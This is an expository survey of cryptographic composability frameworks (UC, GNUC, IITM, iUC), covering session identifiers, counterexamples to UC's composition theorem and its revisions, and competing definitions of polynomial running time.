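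### iUC: entities, roles and defaults

In iUC, a *role* is a piece of code for one task, such as "signer" or "verifier". An *entity* is a combination of a PID, an SID and a role, so (Bob, 17, responder) is Bob acting as responder in what he calls session 17. One machine instance can manage many entities, which all share its state. The CheckID algorithm, which replaces CheckAddress, determines which entities an instance accepts. It must never reject an entity that the instance has accepted before, or accept one that the instance has rejected.

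If the designer does not write a CheckID algorithm, an instance accepts the first entity that someone addresses and afterwards only entities with the same PID and SID. By default, then, an instance represents one party in one session. Other choices produce other kinds of protocol, as these examples from Camenisch and colleagues show:

| Protocol | Entities that one machine instance manages |
|---|---|
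| Ideal signature functionality | All parties and roles in one session |
| Real signature protocol | One party in one role and one session |
| Signature protocol that reuses one key | One party in one role, in all its sessions |
| Common reference string (a public random string for everyone) | All parties, roles and sessions |

In the ISO case study, the SID of a signature entity identifies a key pair, not a run of the key exchange. Bob's entity (Bob, 17, responder) therefore sends its request to (Bob, Bob's key, signer). Existing instances of the signature machine run CheckID in the order they were created, and each rejects the entity because that instance manages a different key. A new instance starts, accepts the entity, and runs its initialization code. It then asks the adversary whether to treat the entity as corrupted, and the adversary must answer immediately. After that, the instance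 processes the request and returns the signature. When it generates Bob's key pair, it also registers the public key with a certificate authority, another ideal functionality.

To check the signature, Alice's machine calls (Alice, Bob's key, verifier). The same instance accepts this entity because the key is the same, and it can check the message against its list of messages that Bob signed. When Bob later starts session 18, his new responder entity again calls (Bob, Bob's key, signer) and reaches the same instance. In GNUC, the second key exchange would have a different path and so would get a new signature machine, unless the designer used a separate construction for sharing keys.

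Designers specify every protocol, real or ideal, with the same template. They must fill in the roles, the corruption model and each machine's main program, but the other fields, such as CheckID, initialization and the details of corruption, are optional. A role can be *public*, callable by the environment and any other protocol, or *private*, callable only by roles in the same protocol. In the case study, everyone can retrieve public keys from the certificate authority, but only the signature functionality can register them. If registration were public, anyone could register a key in Bob's name, and the key exchange could not guarantee anything.

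The calls may form any structure. Two protocols may use each other as subroutines, and a protocol may have any number of top-level machines that the environment can call directly, whereas UC and GNUC allow instances of only one top-level program.

### Agreeing on a session identifier

UC and GNUC assume that all participants in a session share a globally unique session identifier (SID). Their composition theorems use it to distinguish sessions, and ideal functionalities use it to group the parties. In an ideal key exchange, for example, Alice and Bob receive the same key because they call the functionality with the same SID. They must therefore know the SID before the protocol starts, which is why cryptographers call it *pre-established*.

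This is a mild requirement for subroutines. Hofheinz and Shoup note that two parties who want to open a channel within a larger protocol can usually agree on its label by numbering. They already share the path of the larger protocol, so "first channel" or "second channel" is enough to complete the SID. Agreeing on the first SID, at the top of the path, is harder. The environment supplies it in the model, but in practice two computers that have never communicated must agree on one themselves. They can exchange random numbers in an extra round trip before the protocol starts, or one party can choose an SID and send it to the other.

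Many deployed protocols, including the ISO key exchange, do neither. Alice's software may call its run 3 while Bob's calls the matching run 17. Each computer uses its number only to tell its own runs apart and never sends it in a message. Camenisch and colleagues call such numbers *local SIDs*.

A designer could analyse the ISO protocol in a framework with global SIDs by adding an SID to the protocol, which the parties would first have to agree on. Bob uses the same signing key in all his sessions, and the usual way to stop a signature from one session being used in another is to include the SID in the signed text. Bob would then sign (SID, gˣ, gʸ, Alice) instead of (gˣ, gʸ, Alice). The proof would apply to this modified protocol, not the one people use.

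Camenisch and colleagues cite a 2011 argument by Küsters and Tuengerthal that some natural protocols are insecure with local SIDs but become secure when the participants share a global SID. The original Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol illustrates this. Alice sends Bob a random number Nₐ and her name, encrypted with his public key. Bob returns Nₐ and his own random number, N_b, encrypted with her public key. Alice then sends N_b back, encrypted with Bob's public key.

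Gavin Lowe published an attack on this protocol in 1995. Alice starts an ordinary run with Mallory, who is dishonest. Mallory decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it, but he can forward it to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply and sends him N_b, encrypted with his key. Mallory passes N_b on to Bob. Bob now believes that he shares two secret numbers with Alice, but Mallory knows both.

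Suppose that every encrypted message also contains a global SID naming both partners. Bob's reply then contains an SID for Alice and Bob. When Mallory forwards it, Alice expects an SID for Alice and Mallory, so she rejects the message and the attack fails. Lowe's repair works similarly, by adding Bob's name to the second message. A security proof for the version with SIDs would be correct, but anyone who relied on it while running the original protocol would still be vulnerable to Lowe's attack.

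iUC can analyse the ISO protocol without adding anything to it. A single instance of the ideal key-exchange functionality manages all initiators and responders, whatever their local SIDs. When Alice starts run 3 and Bob starts run 17, nothing connects the two. The simulator later tells the functionality which entities belong together, within restrictions that prevent it from, for example, pairing Alice with someone she did not intend to talk to. If two honest entities complete the exchange in the same session, the functionality gives both the same random key, which the adversary does not learn.

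Camenisch and colleagues prove that the ISO protocol with ideal signatures realizes this functionality if the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds, meaning that no efficient attacker who sees gˣ and gʸ can distinguish gˣʸ from a random group element. They then use the composition theorem to replace the ideal signatures with any signature scheme that is unforgeable in the standard sense.

The drawback is that the proof has to treat all sessions at once. Camenisch and colleagues accept this because the ISO sessions share signing keys, so one session cannot be analysed in isolation. For some other protocols, Küsters and Tuengerthal proved theorems within the IITM model that reduce the analysis of many sessions to the analysis of one, without adding SIDs to messages. They applied these theorems to several real-world protocols.

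A designer could imitate the iUC approach in UC or GNUC by putting all sessions of the key exchange into one large machine, with a second layer of SIDs inside it. According to Camenisch and colleagues, the designer would then have to invent conventions for the inner layer, because the frameworks have none. They add that the composition theorems would not allow an ordinary larger protocol to use the result, because many sessions of that protocol would call the same session of the key exchange.

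### Strict structure or flexibility

Hofheinz and Shoup anticipated the complaint that their SIDs are too restrictive. They answer first that an SID describes a protocol's logical structure for the purposes of a proof, and need not match the software running on a real computer. If the restrictions still cause problems, the designer can run several machines as virtual machines inside one container, where they can use a different set of SIDs. Hofheinz and Shoup use this technique to translate into GNUC a construction by Barak and colleagues for secure computation between parties who cannot authenticate each other.

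Their stronger argument is that the simulator in a composition proof has to work out which subprotocol each message belongs to. To do this, it needs to know the whole chain of callers above a machine. A looser framework could provide this information by making machines pass a record of their callers along with their messages, but Hofheinz and Shoup expect the result would look much like GNUC. Giving each machine a single caller also avoids a problem with corruption. If several key exchanges shared one signature machine and the adversary took control of it, the framework would need a rule for which key exchanges to treat as corrupted.

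Hofheinz and Shoup describe the choice between a fixed library and programs supplied at run time as mainly a matter of taste. They prefer the library because it is closer to how people design and deploy protocols. They also left out fully general support for shared subroutines to keep GNUC simple, and believe it is expressive enough without it.

The IITM theorems weaken the argument from composition because they require neither a tree of calls nor globally unique SIDs. The IITM model relies on the fixed wiring between programs instead of the path in an SID, so when a designer replaces SIG, every message on its tapes belongs to the replaced part. But the wiring only identifies the program. If the designer also wants to reduce many sessions to one, the machines must still be able to tell the sessions apart, and a shared SID is the simplest way to do that.

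Camenisch and colleagues argue that frameworks should be flexible because rigid ones encourage imprecise work. When a protocol does not fit the conventions, its designer can either analyse a modified version or leave details out, and they blame such omissions for underspecified protocols and formally incorrect proofs. They also point to the extensions that older frameworks needed. UC required new notation and theorems for shared keys, for services that every protocol can use, and for replacing such a service with a real protocol. iUC covers all of these cases with the same template and two composition theorems. They also show that SUC, a simplified version of UC that Canetti and two colleagues designed for multiparty computation, is a special case of iUC.

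"iUC: Flexible Universal Composability Made Simple" acknowledges that a complete specification cannot be as brief as the informal descriptions common in the literature. The ISO case study supports the paper's claim that iUC is expressive, since it covers the protocol as deployed, with its local SIDs and reused keys. It is weaker evidence that iUC is easy to use, because the framework's designers wrote the specification themselves.

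The designer of a new protocol can include a global SID from the start and then prove security one session at a time, so GNUC's restrictions cause little difficulty. If a protocol is already in use, however, its messages are fixed. When those messages contain no shared SID, a proof that follows the conventions of UC and GNUC applies to a different protocol, and the freedom of IITM and iUC is worth the extra work of analysing many sessions together.

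## A counterexample to the composition theorem and the revisions of UC

In the version of UC that Canetti posted in December 2005, usually called UC05, a caller could start any program under any identity. Hofheinz and Shoup used this freedom to construct a counterexample to the composition theorem, the framework's central result. Canetti has since revised the theorem's conditions twice, and the designers of the IITM model found a counterexample to the first revision.

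### The forwarder and the flipper

The counterexample starts with two single-party protocols. The *forwarder* waits for a start message from the environment and passes it to the adversary. It then waits for a bit b from the adversary and outputs b. The *flipper* does the same but outputs 1 − b. Both respond to any out-of-order message with an error message.

The flipper realizes the forwarder. Whenever an adversary would send b to the flipper, the simulator sends 1 − b to the forwarder, so the environment sees the same output. The same argument works in the other direction, so each protocol realizes the other. This is the right result, since the adversary freely chooses the output of both. Hofheinz and Shoup believe that any reasonable framework should allow the proof.

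A larger protocol, the *chooser*, receives a bit c from the environment and starts a subroutine, which is the forwarder if c is 0 and the flipper if c is 1. It gives the subroutine the same identity in both cases and passes the subroutine's output to the environment. According to the composition theorem, a designer may replace the forwarder with the flipper inside the chooser. The modified chooser runs the flipper whatever c is, and for every attack on it, some simulator should produce the same effect against the original chooser.

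The following environment shows that no simulator can:

1. It picks c at random and gives it to the chooser.
2. The subroutine starts and contacts the adversary. The dummy adversary reports the subroutine's identity to the environment.
3. The environment tells the dummy adversary to send the subroutine the bit 0.
4. If the chooser then outputs 1, the environment outputs 1. If the chooser outputs 0 or an error, the environment outputs 0.

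In the modified chooser, the flipper always turns the 0 into a 1, so the environment outputs 1 with probability 1. Against the original chooser, the simulator has to produce the same result, but the bit it needs to send depends on c:

| c | Subroutine of the modified chooser | Subroutine of the original chooser | Bit the simulator must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flipper | Forwarder | 1 |
| 1 | Flipper | Flipper | 0 |

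The simulator receives only a start message and an identity, neither of which depends on c. Any bit it sends is therefore wrong with probability 1/2, so the environment outputs 1 with probability at most 1/2. A difference of 1/2 is not negligible, so the theorem fails.

In UC05, the simulator could also create the subroutine itself before the chooser does, because the environment must activate the adversary before any protocol machine and the adversary may create machines. But the simulator would then have to guess the program instead of the bit. If it creates a subroutine that runs the flipper, for example, and c turns out to be 0, the chooser finds the wrong program under that identity, receives an error signal and passes it to the environment.

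### What the simulator would need to know

The composition proof relies on a simulator that passes each message for the replaced subroutine to that subroutine's own simulator. Hofheinz and Shoup call this routing the crux of the proof and consider its description in UC05 incomplete. A machine's identity alone is not enough to route a message, because replacing a subroutine changes the code inside a party without changing the adversary's view of that party's interface.

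Showing the adversary the code of every machine that sends it a message is not a sufficient repair. It would be enough for the chooser, because the simulator could then flip the bit for the forwarder and leave it alone for the flipper. But a similar counterexample works one level down, where the forwarder and the flipper each call a helper that requests a bit from the adversary and returns it. The forwarder outputs this bit unchanged and the flipper inverts it. The adversary now communicates only with the helper, whose code is the same in both cases.

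The simulator therefore needs the whole chain of callers, which GNUC records in the SID. In GNUC, the helper's path would include the forwarder's name in one case and the flipper's in the other, so the simulator could determine from the path which bits to flip.

Hofheinz and Shoup considered repairing UC itself, as Canetti chose to do, but decided against it. They expected the repair to make the framework even more complex and to change the machine model so extensively that keeping the rest of the specification consistent would take extreme care.

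### Versions from 2000 to 2005

UC changed a good deal before anyone published the counterexample. Canetti's 2000 and 2001 versions had no separate model of distributed computation and used different models for running a protocol and for the ideal process. The composition theorem allowed a protocol to replace an ideal functionality that it realized. Other assumptions about communication or corruption led to variants of the basic model, and the theorem needed a new proof for each one.

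In January 2005, Canetti introduced a general model of machines that can create and address one another during a run. Ideal functionalities became a special kind of protocol within this model, and assumptions such as authenticated channels became functionalities that a protocol can call. One theorem then covered all these cases, and it was more general because a designer could now replace any subroutine protocol with another that realizes it. The chooser exploits this model by deciding during the run which program to start under a given identity. In a fixed network, the forwarder and the flipper would be two separate machines with their own connections, and the simulator could tell them apart.

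Later in January, Canetti replaced the definition of polynomial time after Hofheinz pointed out shortcomings in it. In December, he revised the definition of security against the dummy adversary because Küsters had found an error in the proof that security against this adversary implies security against every other adversary. The revised result was also false, because of a problem with running time. The December version also let designers state security in concrete numbers by specifying the *emulation slack*, which is the probability of telling the two systems apart, and the *simulation overhead*, which is the difference in running time between the simulator and the adversary it imitates.

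### The 2013 version

In 2013, Canetti acknowledged that Hofheinz and Shoup had found "a number of flaws" in earlier versions. He answered the counterexample by strengthening the theorem's condition that protocols be *subroutine respecting*. The condition now also required the adversary to know the identities and programs of all subroutines. To satisfy it, each machine notifies the adversary when it first becomes active, sending its own code and information about its parent.

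These notifications let the simulator handle the chooser, because it learns whether the subroutine is the forwarder or the flipper before it has to send a bit. In the version with a helper, the helper's notification identifies its parent, which is again enough to decide. Canetti did not adopt GNUC's tree of calls. He granted that it simplifies arguments about a natural class of protocols but objected that GNUC cannot represent other, equally natural classes.

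The 2013 version also let the environment give inputs to a protocol under the identities of other machines. The composition proof depends on this, because the environment that runs the larger protocol internally has to call the subroutine in the name of that protocol's machines. The one exception was that the environment could not use an identity with the same SID as the session under test. The designers of the IITM model suppose this exception was meant to stop the environment from joining the session in the name of an honest party.

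### A counterexample to the 2013 theorem

The exception causes the theorem to fail again, as the IITM designers showed with three simple protocols:

- π returns 0 to every caller.
- φ also returns 0, unless the caller has the same SID as φ itself, in which case it returns 1.
- ρ passes its inputs to a subroutine and returns the answers. It starts the subroutine under its own SID, with a different PID, which the 2013 rules permit.

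π realizes φ, because only a call from the session's own SID would reveal a difference, and the environment may not make one. But ρ makes exactly this call. With π as its subroutine, ρ always outputs 0, and with φ it always outputs 1, so any environment can tell the two systems apart with certainty.

This time the problem is in the rules for the environment, and the simulator has all the information it needs. The definition tests π only against environments that are forbidden to use certain identities, but the theorem allows callers that use them. The composition proof cannot turn such a caller into a permitted environment.

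Neither of the two obvious repairs works well. The first is to require a different SID at every level of a protocol, but the IITM designers constructed another counterexample that satisfies this rule. The second is to drop the exception and let the environment use any identity, but published security proofs rely on the exception. Canetti, Jain and Scafuro, for instance, used it in 2014 to prevent the environment from accessing part of a global random oracle, an idealized random function that all protocols share. Such proofs might no longer hold against a more powerful environment.

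The IITM designers also objected to the definition of security in the 2013 version. They found that an environment could distinguish real from ideal systems in ways that correspond to no realistic attack. It could prevent a real protocol from using some of its subroutines, read what a subroutine returned to its caller, stop the simulator from reaching the ideal functionality, or exhaust a machine's running time.

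Suppose an auction protocol sends bids over ideal secure channels. If the environment can intercept a bid as the channel delivers it, the environment can recognise the real system, because the ideal auction has no such channels. The protocol then fails to meet the definition, even though it has no weakness that a real attacker could use. The IITM designers argue that in common settings, some of these attacks make it impossible to prove that any real protocol realizes any ideal one, and that the literature simply ignores the problem.

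Fixing one of the two complaints would make the other worse. The exception that breaks the composition theorem prevents the environment from intercepting outputs of subroutines that share the tested session's SID. Removing the exception to save the theorem would expose those subroutines too.

### The 2018 version and its successors

In December 2018, Canetti added *identity-bounded environments* to the definition and changed the theorem to require that the calling protocol be *compliant*. These changes suggest a third repair, which keeps a limit on the identities an environment may use and applies the theorem only to callers that respect the same limit. The theorem would then not cover a caller like ρ, which uses an identity that no environment in the test could use. If the conditions work this way, the designer of every larger protocol has another property to check.

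Other changes concern Hofheinz and Shoup's objections. Two machines may now have the same identity if their programs differ, so an identity alone no longer determines which machine receives a message. The adversary can now write only to existing machines, whereas in UC05 it could create machines that posed as part of an honest party. The directory machine, also new in 2018, gives the adversary a record of the protocol's structure.

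| Version of UC | Change to the theorem or its conditions | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Any subroutine protocol can be replaced, within one general model | Separate proofs for extensions of the model |
| 2013 | The adversary must know the identities and programs of subroutines | The flipper counterexample |
| 2018 | Limits on the environment's identities, matched by a condition on callers | Apparently the failure with shared SIDs |

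It is less clear whether the 2018 version stops the unrealistic attacks. Canetti credits many of its changes to comments from colleagues and an anonymous referee, but his list does not link changes to particular criticisms. The IITM designers left this version out of their discussion because it appeared while their own paper was under review. Repairing the theorem would not by itself remove the attacks, since they affect the proof that a single protocol realizes its functionality, before any composition.

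Canetti posted further versions in August 2019 and February 2020. The February version is the last of fifteen revisions listed on the Cryptology ePrint Archive. The *Journal of the ACM* published Canetti's 94-page paper in 2020, nineteen years after the conference version. Camenisch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developing a sound and usable framework takes many years "if not decades".

### Do the flaws matter for published proofs?

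Hofheinz and Shoup write that none of their objections reveals a gap in the security proof of an existing protocol. They regard the problems as artifacts of how UC05 is formulated, and they designed GNUC so that existing results would carry over with minimal changes. The IITM designers, by contrast, hold that the flaws in UC05 often formally invalidate published proofs, and that those in the 2013 version invalidate most, if not all, of the UC literature.

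In a typical UC paper, the authors first prove that a protocol π realizes a functionality F, and then use the composition theorem to put π inside a larger protocol. The flipper counterexample and its 2013 successor affect only the second step. Both depend on odd behaviour, such as starting two different programs under one identity or giving a different answer when the caller's SID matches. Few designers would have a practical reason to do either. For an ordinary protocol, one could probably repair the argument by checking that the simulator can recognise the subroutine and that the caller's identity makes no difference. These checks are still necessary because the theorem as published does not justify the conclusion.

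The unrealistic attacks are more serious because they affect the first step. If the environment can read the messages inside a secure channel, the claim that π realizes F may be false as written, however good the cryptography is. Hofheinz and Shoup similarly call many typical security claims "simply false" under UC05's corruption rules. This is hard to reconcile with their assurance that existing proofs have no gaps, unless "proof" means an argument about the model its writer had in mind. Protocol designers assumed sensible rules for corruption and for the environment, which differed from those in the written definition, and their arguments may well be right under the rules they assumed.

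On this reading, the two groups are closer than their language suggests. The IITM designers also think that the cryptographic ideas might still be valid and that most UC results could be transferred to a sound model. Neither group bases its argument on a published protocol that an attacker can break. They differ over whether a proof is acceptable when its argument seems right but the theorem it cites is false, which the IITM designers find "highly unsatisfying". Their standard is right for a framework whose main selling point is that a designer can cite a theorem without looking inside the components. But the evidence favours Hofheinz and Shoup on the narrower question of whether the protocols themselves are in danger.

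Canetti says that the "overall spirit" of the definitions and results has stayed the same, while many important details have changed. He considers the earlier versions to be of only historic significance. But many published proofs refer to those versions, and a reader who wants to rely on such a proof must check whether it used a detail that later changed.

The revisions could affect proofs that use F_syn, the functionality for synchronous communication. F_syn was supposed to guarantee that messages arrive, but Canetti reported in 2013 that the 2005 formulation did not do so. Any proof that used that formulation to show that a protocol finishes therefore relied on a guarantee that F_syn did not provide. Canetti corrected the formulation in 2013 and changed it again in 2018 to guarantee that communication rounds always advance.

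## What counts as polynomial time

An algorithm that takes a single input runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the input's length. A protocol machine receives messages from callers, subroutines and the adversary throughout a run, so a definition of efficiency has to specify how much work each message allows the machine to do. Constructive cryptography leaves this definition open, but every framework with a fixed machine model has to choose one, and UC05's choice made its theorem about the dummy adversary false.

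The simplest proposal limits each activation, so that a machine may take polynomially many steps in the length of the message it has just received. Suppose two machines each answer a message by sending back two copies of it. Both are efficient by this measure, since copying a message takes time proportional to its length. But a one-bit message grows to 2ⁿ bits after n exchanges, which is more than 10³⁰ bits after 100 exchanges. Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh point out in *Polynomial Runtime in Simulatability Definitions* that a single machine can do the same by sending itself ever longer messages. Backes and colleagues define an automaton's running time through a Turing machine that implements the whole automaton, because the running time of single transitions does not compose.

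A definition of polynomial time that is too generous lets the environment run for 2ᵏ steps and try every k-bit key. One that is too strict excludes ordinary protocols, or lets the environment tell the real system from the ideal one by watching which machine runs out of time first. The definition must also count the combined environment in the composition proof as efficient.

### A fixed allowance for each machine

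Canetti's 2001 paper and the original version of reactive simulatability use the strictest rule. Each machine M has its own polynomial p_M and halts after p_M(k) steps over the whole run, whatever messages it receives. The doubling machines are harmless under this rule because they soon halt. The rule suits tasks of known size, such as a key exchange with three messages of fixed length.

Limiting each machine's total running time to a fixed polynomial in the security parameter k fails for services that anyone may use repeatedly. Let k be 100, and suppose an ideal encryption functionality may take k³ steps, which is one million. Reading a 1,000-bit message takes at least 1,000 steps, so 1,000 such messages use up its allowance, even if they are all nonsense. An environment that may take k⁴ steps can send that many. In the real system, each party encrypts on its own computer with its own allowance,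 so the machines stop at different times and the environment can tell the two systems apart. To match the ideal system, the real parties would all have to stop as soon as one of them had received too many inputs, and they may have no way of knowing when that happens.

Putting the limit into the relays that connect the parties to the functionality does not help. Hofheinz and colleagues explain that the relays disappear when a designer uses the functionality inside a larger protocol, leaving it unprotected.

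The simulator is equally vulnerable because Canetti's definition chooses it before the environment, so the environment may have a larger running-time allowance. The environment can send the simulator meaningless messages until it halts, and the ideal functionality must then resemble the real protocol without the simulator's help. Hofheinz and colleagues conclude that no real protocol can realize the original ideal functionalities for public-key encryption and signatures unless it uses some other ideal functionality.

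Reactive simulatability avoids part of the problem because its default definition lets the simulator depend on the user H, so the simulator can have enough running time to outlast H. Under universal simulatability, where one simulator must work for every H, H can again use up the simulator's running time. The framework's length functions were introduced to fix this. A machine that sets its length function for a port to zero ignores everything that arrives there without using any running time.

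Hofheinz and colleagues had three objections to the repair:

- The designer must still fix limits on the length of messages and the number of encryptions. An ideal system that is supposed to describe encryption in general becomes a family of systems, one for each choice of limits.
- Fairness conditions lose their meaning. One such condition requires the adversary to deliver every message after polynomially many activations, but an adversary that has halted can deliver nothing.
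- A real machine may be unable to block one connection while it listens on another. Their example is a computer with a dial-in Internet connection.

Other repairs had similar problems. One proposal placed a filter, called a *guard*, in front of a machine to reject or change incoming messages without using any of the machine's time. Guards can block meaningless messages, but a channel can still run out of time if its users send more legitimate messages than its designer allowed for.

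Another proposal, for public-key encryption, limited the running time of each activation and then considered only environments that kept the whole run polynomial in both the real and the ideal system. This works for encryption, but some functionalities answer every message from the adversary immediately. An adversary can do the same, so the two can exchange messages forever, and no environment can guarantee a polynomial run. A definition that quantifies over the permitted environments is then trivially satisfied because there are none.

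### UC05: time in exchange for input

UC05 ties running time to input. In the slightly simplified form that Hofheinz and Shoup give, a machine runs in polynomial time if there is a polynomial p such that its total number of steps is at most

> p(Δ), where Δ = bits received as input − bits sent as input to subroutines

Only messages from a caller count as input, not outputs from subroutines or messages from the adversary. The adversary counts as a subroutine of the environment, so the environment's messages determine how long it may run.

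A service no longer runs out of time when it receives more requests, since 1,000 requests of 1,000 bits each add a million to Δ. The subtraction prevents machines from increasing the system's total allowance by sending each other input. A machine that passes on everything it receives has no allowance left, so all the allowances in the system come from what the environment supplied. A protocol therefore remains polynomial when another polynomial subroutine replaces one of its subroutines.

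The trouble begins when information reaches a machine by any route other than its input tape. Suppose the environment gives Alice a message of 10,000 bits, and she sends it to Bob through an ideal secure channel:

1. Alice receives 10,000 bits of input, so her Δ is 10,000.
2. She passes the message to the channel as input. Her Δ falls to zero, or below zero once she adds Bob's name.
3. The channel delivers the message to Bob as the output of a subroutine. Bob has received no input of his own, so his Δ is still zero.
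4. Bob's allowance is p(0), a constant. If it is below 10,000, he cannot even read the message.

A larger constant would not solve the problem, because the environment can choose a longer message. The only solution is *padding*, in which the environment sends Bob a meaningless string as input to give him more running time, and gives Alice more input than she has to pass on. If Bob's polynomial is n², 100 meaningless bits are enough for him to read this message.

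The relays of an ideal functionality also need padding to pass on long outputs. An honest party needs padding too, because otherwise it may run out of time before finishing its real work if an adversary floods it with useless messages.

Padding also undermines the separation between a specification and its implementation. Suppose a protocol that realizes an ideal auction makes many calls to subroutines. Each call reduces the protocol's allowance, so the environment has to supply padding for the subroutines as well as for the protocol's own computation. The environment must be able to use the ideal auction in exactly the same way, so the ideal auction has to accept padding that only makes sense for one implementation. A second implementation with more subroutines may need a different amount. Hofheinz and Shoup think a designer could write a functionality that accommodates both, but they note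 that many, if not most, protocols written for UC05 omit padding.

They also object that the rule depends on how machines encode their data. The number 1,000,000 has 7 digits in decimal and 20 in binary. A machine that receives it in decimal and passes it on in binary loses 13 from its Δ, and a machine that does the reverse gains 13. Definitions in complexity theory normally don't depend on such choices, because changing the base of a number changes its length only by a constant factor. But that change can make a positive difference between two lengths negative.

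More seriously, the rule interferes with the usual proof that the dummy adversary is the hardest to simulate. That proof moves an arbitrary adversary A into the environment and puts the dummy in its place, but under UC05's rule the two can have different allowances. Suppose A receives n bits from the environment and may take n² steps. It can then read a protocol message much longer than n bits and report a single bit about it. A dummy adversary whose allowance grows only linearly with its input cannot forward that message unless the environment sends it padding, which A did not need. The padding also reduces the environment's own allowance, because the adversary counts as the environment's subroutine.

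A proof of the dummy adversary theorem would have to reconcile these budgets in every case, which is impossible in UC05. *Polynomial Runtime and Composability* (Hofheinz, Unruh and Müller-Quade, 2009) gives a counterexample that, according to Hofheinz and Shoup, shows the theorem is false for reasons of running time. UC05's proof of the composition theorem relies essentially on the dummy adversary, so it has a gap even for protocols that avoid the identity trick of the forwarder and the flipper.

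### Reactive polynomial time

Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh had been looking for an alternative since early 2005. They asked how much work a whole system does by the time its user has seen a given amount of communication, instead of giving each machine an allowance.

A 2005 definition, called *continuously polynomial*, lets the user H take a number of steps per activation that is polynomial in k and the length of everything H has received so far. H may run forever and eventually break any encryption that rests on a computational assumption. The definition compares the real and ideal systems only on polynomial-length prefixes of H's view, within which H and the adversary take only polynomially many steps.

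The adversary's limit is a polynomial in k and the length of the messages that it and H exchange, in both directions, over two dedicated connections. Counting both directions allows for a dummy adversary, which forwards messages between H and the protocol. If only one direction counted, it might be unable to forward a long message in the other. The connections have to be dedicated because the composition proof regroups machines. Otherwise, a connection that led to a protocol machine in one step of the proof could lead to H in the next, which would change the adversary's limit.

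The main condition on the protocol is that the total length of the messages its machines send must be at most polynomial in k and the length of what they receive from outside. A designer does not have to fix a lifetime for any machine. *A Simple Model of Polynomial Time UC*, by the same researchers (Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Unruh, 2006), proposed a simpler rule, which requires protocols to run in time polynomial in the length of their inputs.

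The 2009 paper by Hofheinz and colleagues introduced *reactive polynomial time*, which they describe as simple to work with, faithful to intuition and compatible with a composition theorem. The environment must run in time polynomial in the security parameter k, whatever it is connected to. A protocol is acceptable if, with any such environment, it takes only polynomially many steps over the whole run, except with negligible probability.

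Alice's 10,000-bit message needs no padding under this definition. An efficient environment can only write a message of polynomial length, so Bob needs only polynomially many steps to read it, regardless of how it reached him.

Hofheinz and Shoup see a small technical flaw in the condition on environments. An environment that meets the condition is hard to construct, because an adversary or protocol could send it a message too long to process within its limit. Constructing one requires special assumptions about how machines read their messages.

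A bigger drawback is that two efficient protocols can combine into one that never stops. Hofheinz and Shoup give an example with three one-party protocols:

- The *relay* passes each message from its caller to the adversary, and each message from the adversary to its caller.
- The *echo* sends each message straight back to its caller.
- The *returner* passes its first message from the environment to a subroutine. After that, it sends everything it receives from the subroutine straight back to the subroutine.

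The relay and the echo each do a small amount of work per message, so both are efficient. The echo realizes the relay if the definition puts no further limit on simulators. Whenever the relay passes a message to the simulator, the simulator sends it back, and the environment sees what the echo would have produced.

When the returner uses the relay with the dummy adversary, every message sent to the relay reaches the environment, which must act before anything else happens. The combination is therefore efficient. If the echo replaces the relay, a single message from the environment travels between the returner and the echo forever, and no other machine becomes active again.

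The 2009 composition theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the combined protocol is efficient. A designer who replaces an ideal channel with a real one must therefore analyse the running time of the whole protocol, including parts that someone else may have written. Hofheinz and Shoup consider this a significant loss, because the point of composition is to avoid analysing the parts together.

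In 2005, Hofheinz and colleagues had already defended this property of their earlier definition as a "necessary evil". They had constructed two protocols that were each efficient by any intuitive standard but inefficient when combined. The returner and the echo support their argument, because a definition that admits both and allows any two protocols to be connected must also admit an endless loop. The only ways to avoid the loop are to exclude a protocol that seems harmless or to adopt a definition under which the echo does not realize the relay, as GNUC does. Hofheinz and colleagues also defined a narrower class of protocols that is closed under composition.

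### GNUC: limits on the adversary's messages

GNUC, like reactive polynomial time, measures all the protocol machines together. An environment is *well-behaved* if the total length of the messages it sends is at most a fixed polynomial in k, and if it runs in time polynomial in the length of the messages it receives. It can therefore always read a long message, but it cannot use the extra time to send more than its limit. A protocol runs in polynomial time if there is a polynomial p such that

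> t ≤ p(f)

except with negligible probability. Here t is the total number of steps of all protocol machines, and f is the total length of the messages that the environment sends to the protocol and to the dummy adversary. One polynomial has to work for every well-behaved environment.

In the channel example, the environment's message to Alice adds at least 10,000 to f. The bound does not restrict Bob's share of the work, so he can read the message without padding. Changing how machines encode their data has little effect because f is a sum of lengths, with nothing subtracted.

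Hofheinz and Shoup prove that if one session of a protocol meets this bound, any number of sessions do too. If an environment could make many sessions together exceed the bound, at least one session would exceed it for its own share of the messages. A new environment guesses which session will be the first to do so, connects to a real copy of that session, and simulates the others internally, stopping the run if one of them exceeds its limit. There are at most polynomially many sessions, so the guess is right often enough to contradict the assumption that a single session meets the bound.

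To stop the endless loop, GNUC places two limits on every adversary, including simulators. The adversary is *time-bounded* if it and the protocol together take at most polynomially many steps, measured in f. It is *flow-bounded* if there is a polynomial q such that, except with negligible probability,

> length of its messages to the protocol ≤ q(length of the environment's messages to it)

The simulator that made the relay look like the echo is not flow-bounded, because it sends messages to the relay although the environment has sent it nothing. (The constant q(0) does not cover these messages. Every message in GNUC contains k written as a string of k ones, so for large k even one message is longer than q(0).) The echo therefore does not realize the relay in GNUC, and a designer may not exchange them. With this restriction, it follows from the composition theorem that the combined protocol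 runs in polynomial time, so this does not have to be assumed.

The restriction does not exclude real attacks. Hofheinz and Shoup point out that any attack on a deployed protocol can be written as an environment that uses the dummy adversary, which is flow-bounded for every polynomial-time protocol. All other adversaries exist only inside proofs. The restriction is still a problem for a designer whose simulator has a good reason to send an unprovoked message.

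Some of these difficulties disappear if the ideal functionality makes the simulator send enough at the right moment. GNUC's ideal authenticated channel shows the adversary Alice's message, and the adversary must send the whole message back to have it delivered, even though the channel has already stored it. In any sensible implementation, the environment has to instruct the dummy adversary to deliver a network message of comparable length. The simulator therefore receives about as much from the environment as it has to send, and remains flow-bounded. If a larger protocol uses the channel, the same convention keeps that protocol's simulator within bounds.

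A secure channel cannot show the adversary the message, so the adversary returns the information that the channel is allowed to leak. For a channel that reveals only the message's length, this might be a string of that many ones. Hofheinz and Shoup admit that such rules make an ideal functionality depend somewhat on its likely implementation. They think this is hard to avoid, and point out that it affects only the adversary's connection to the functionality, not the interface that callers see.

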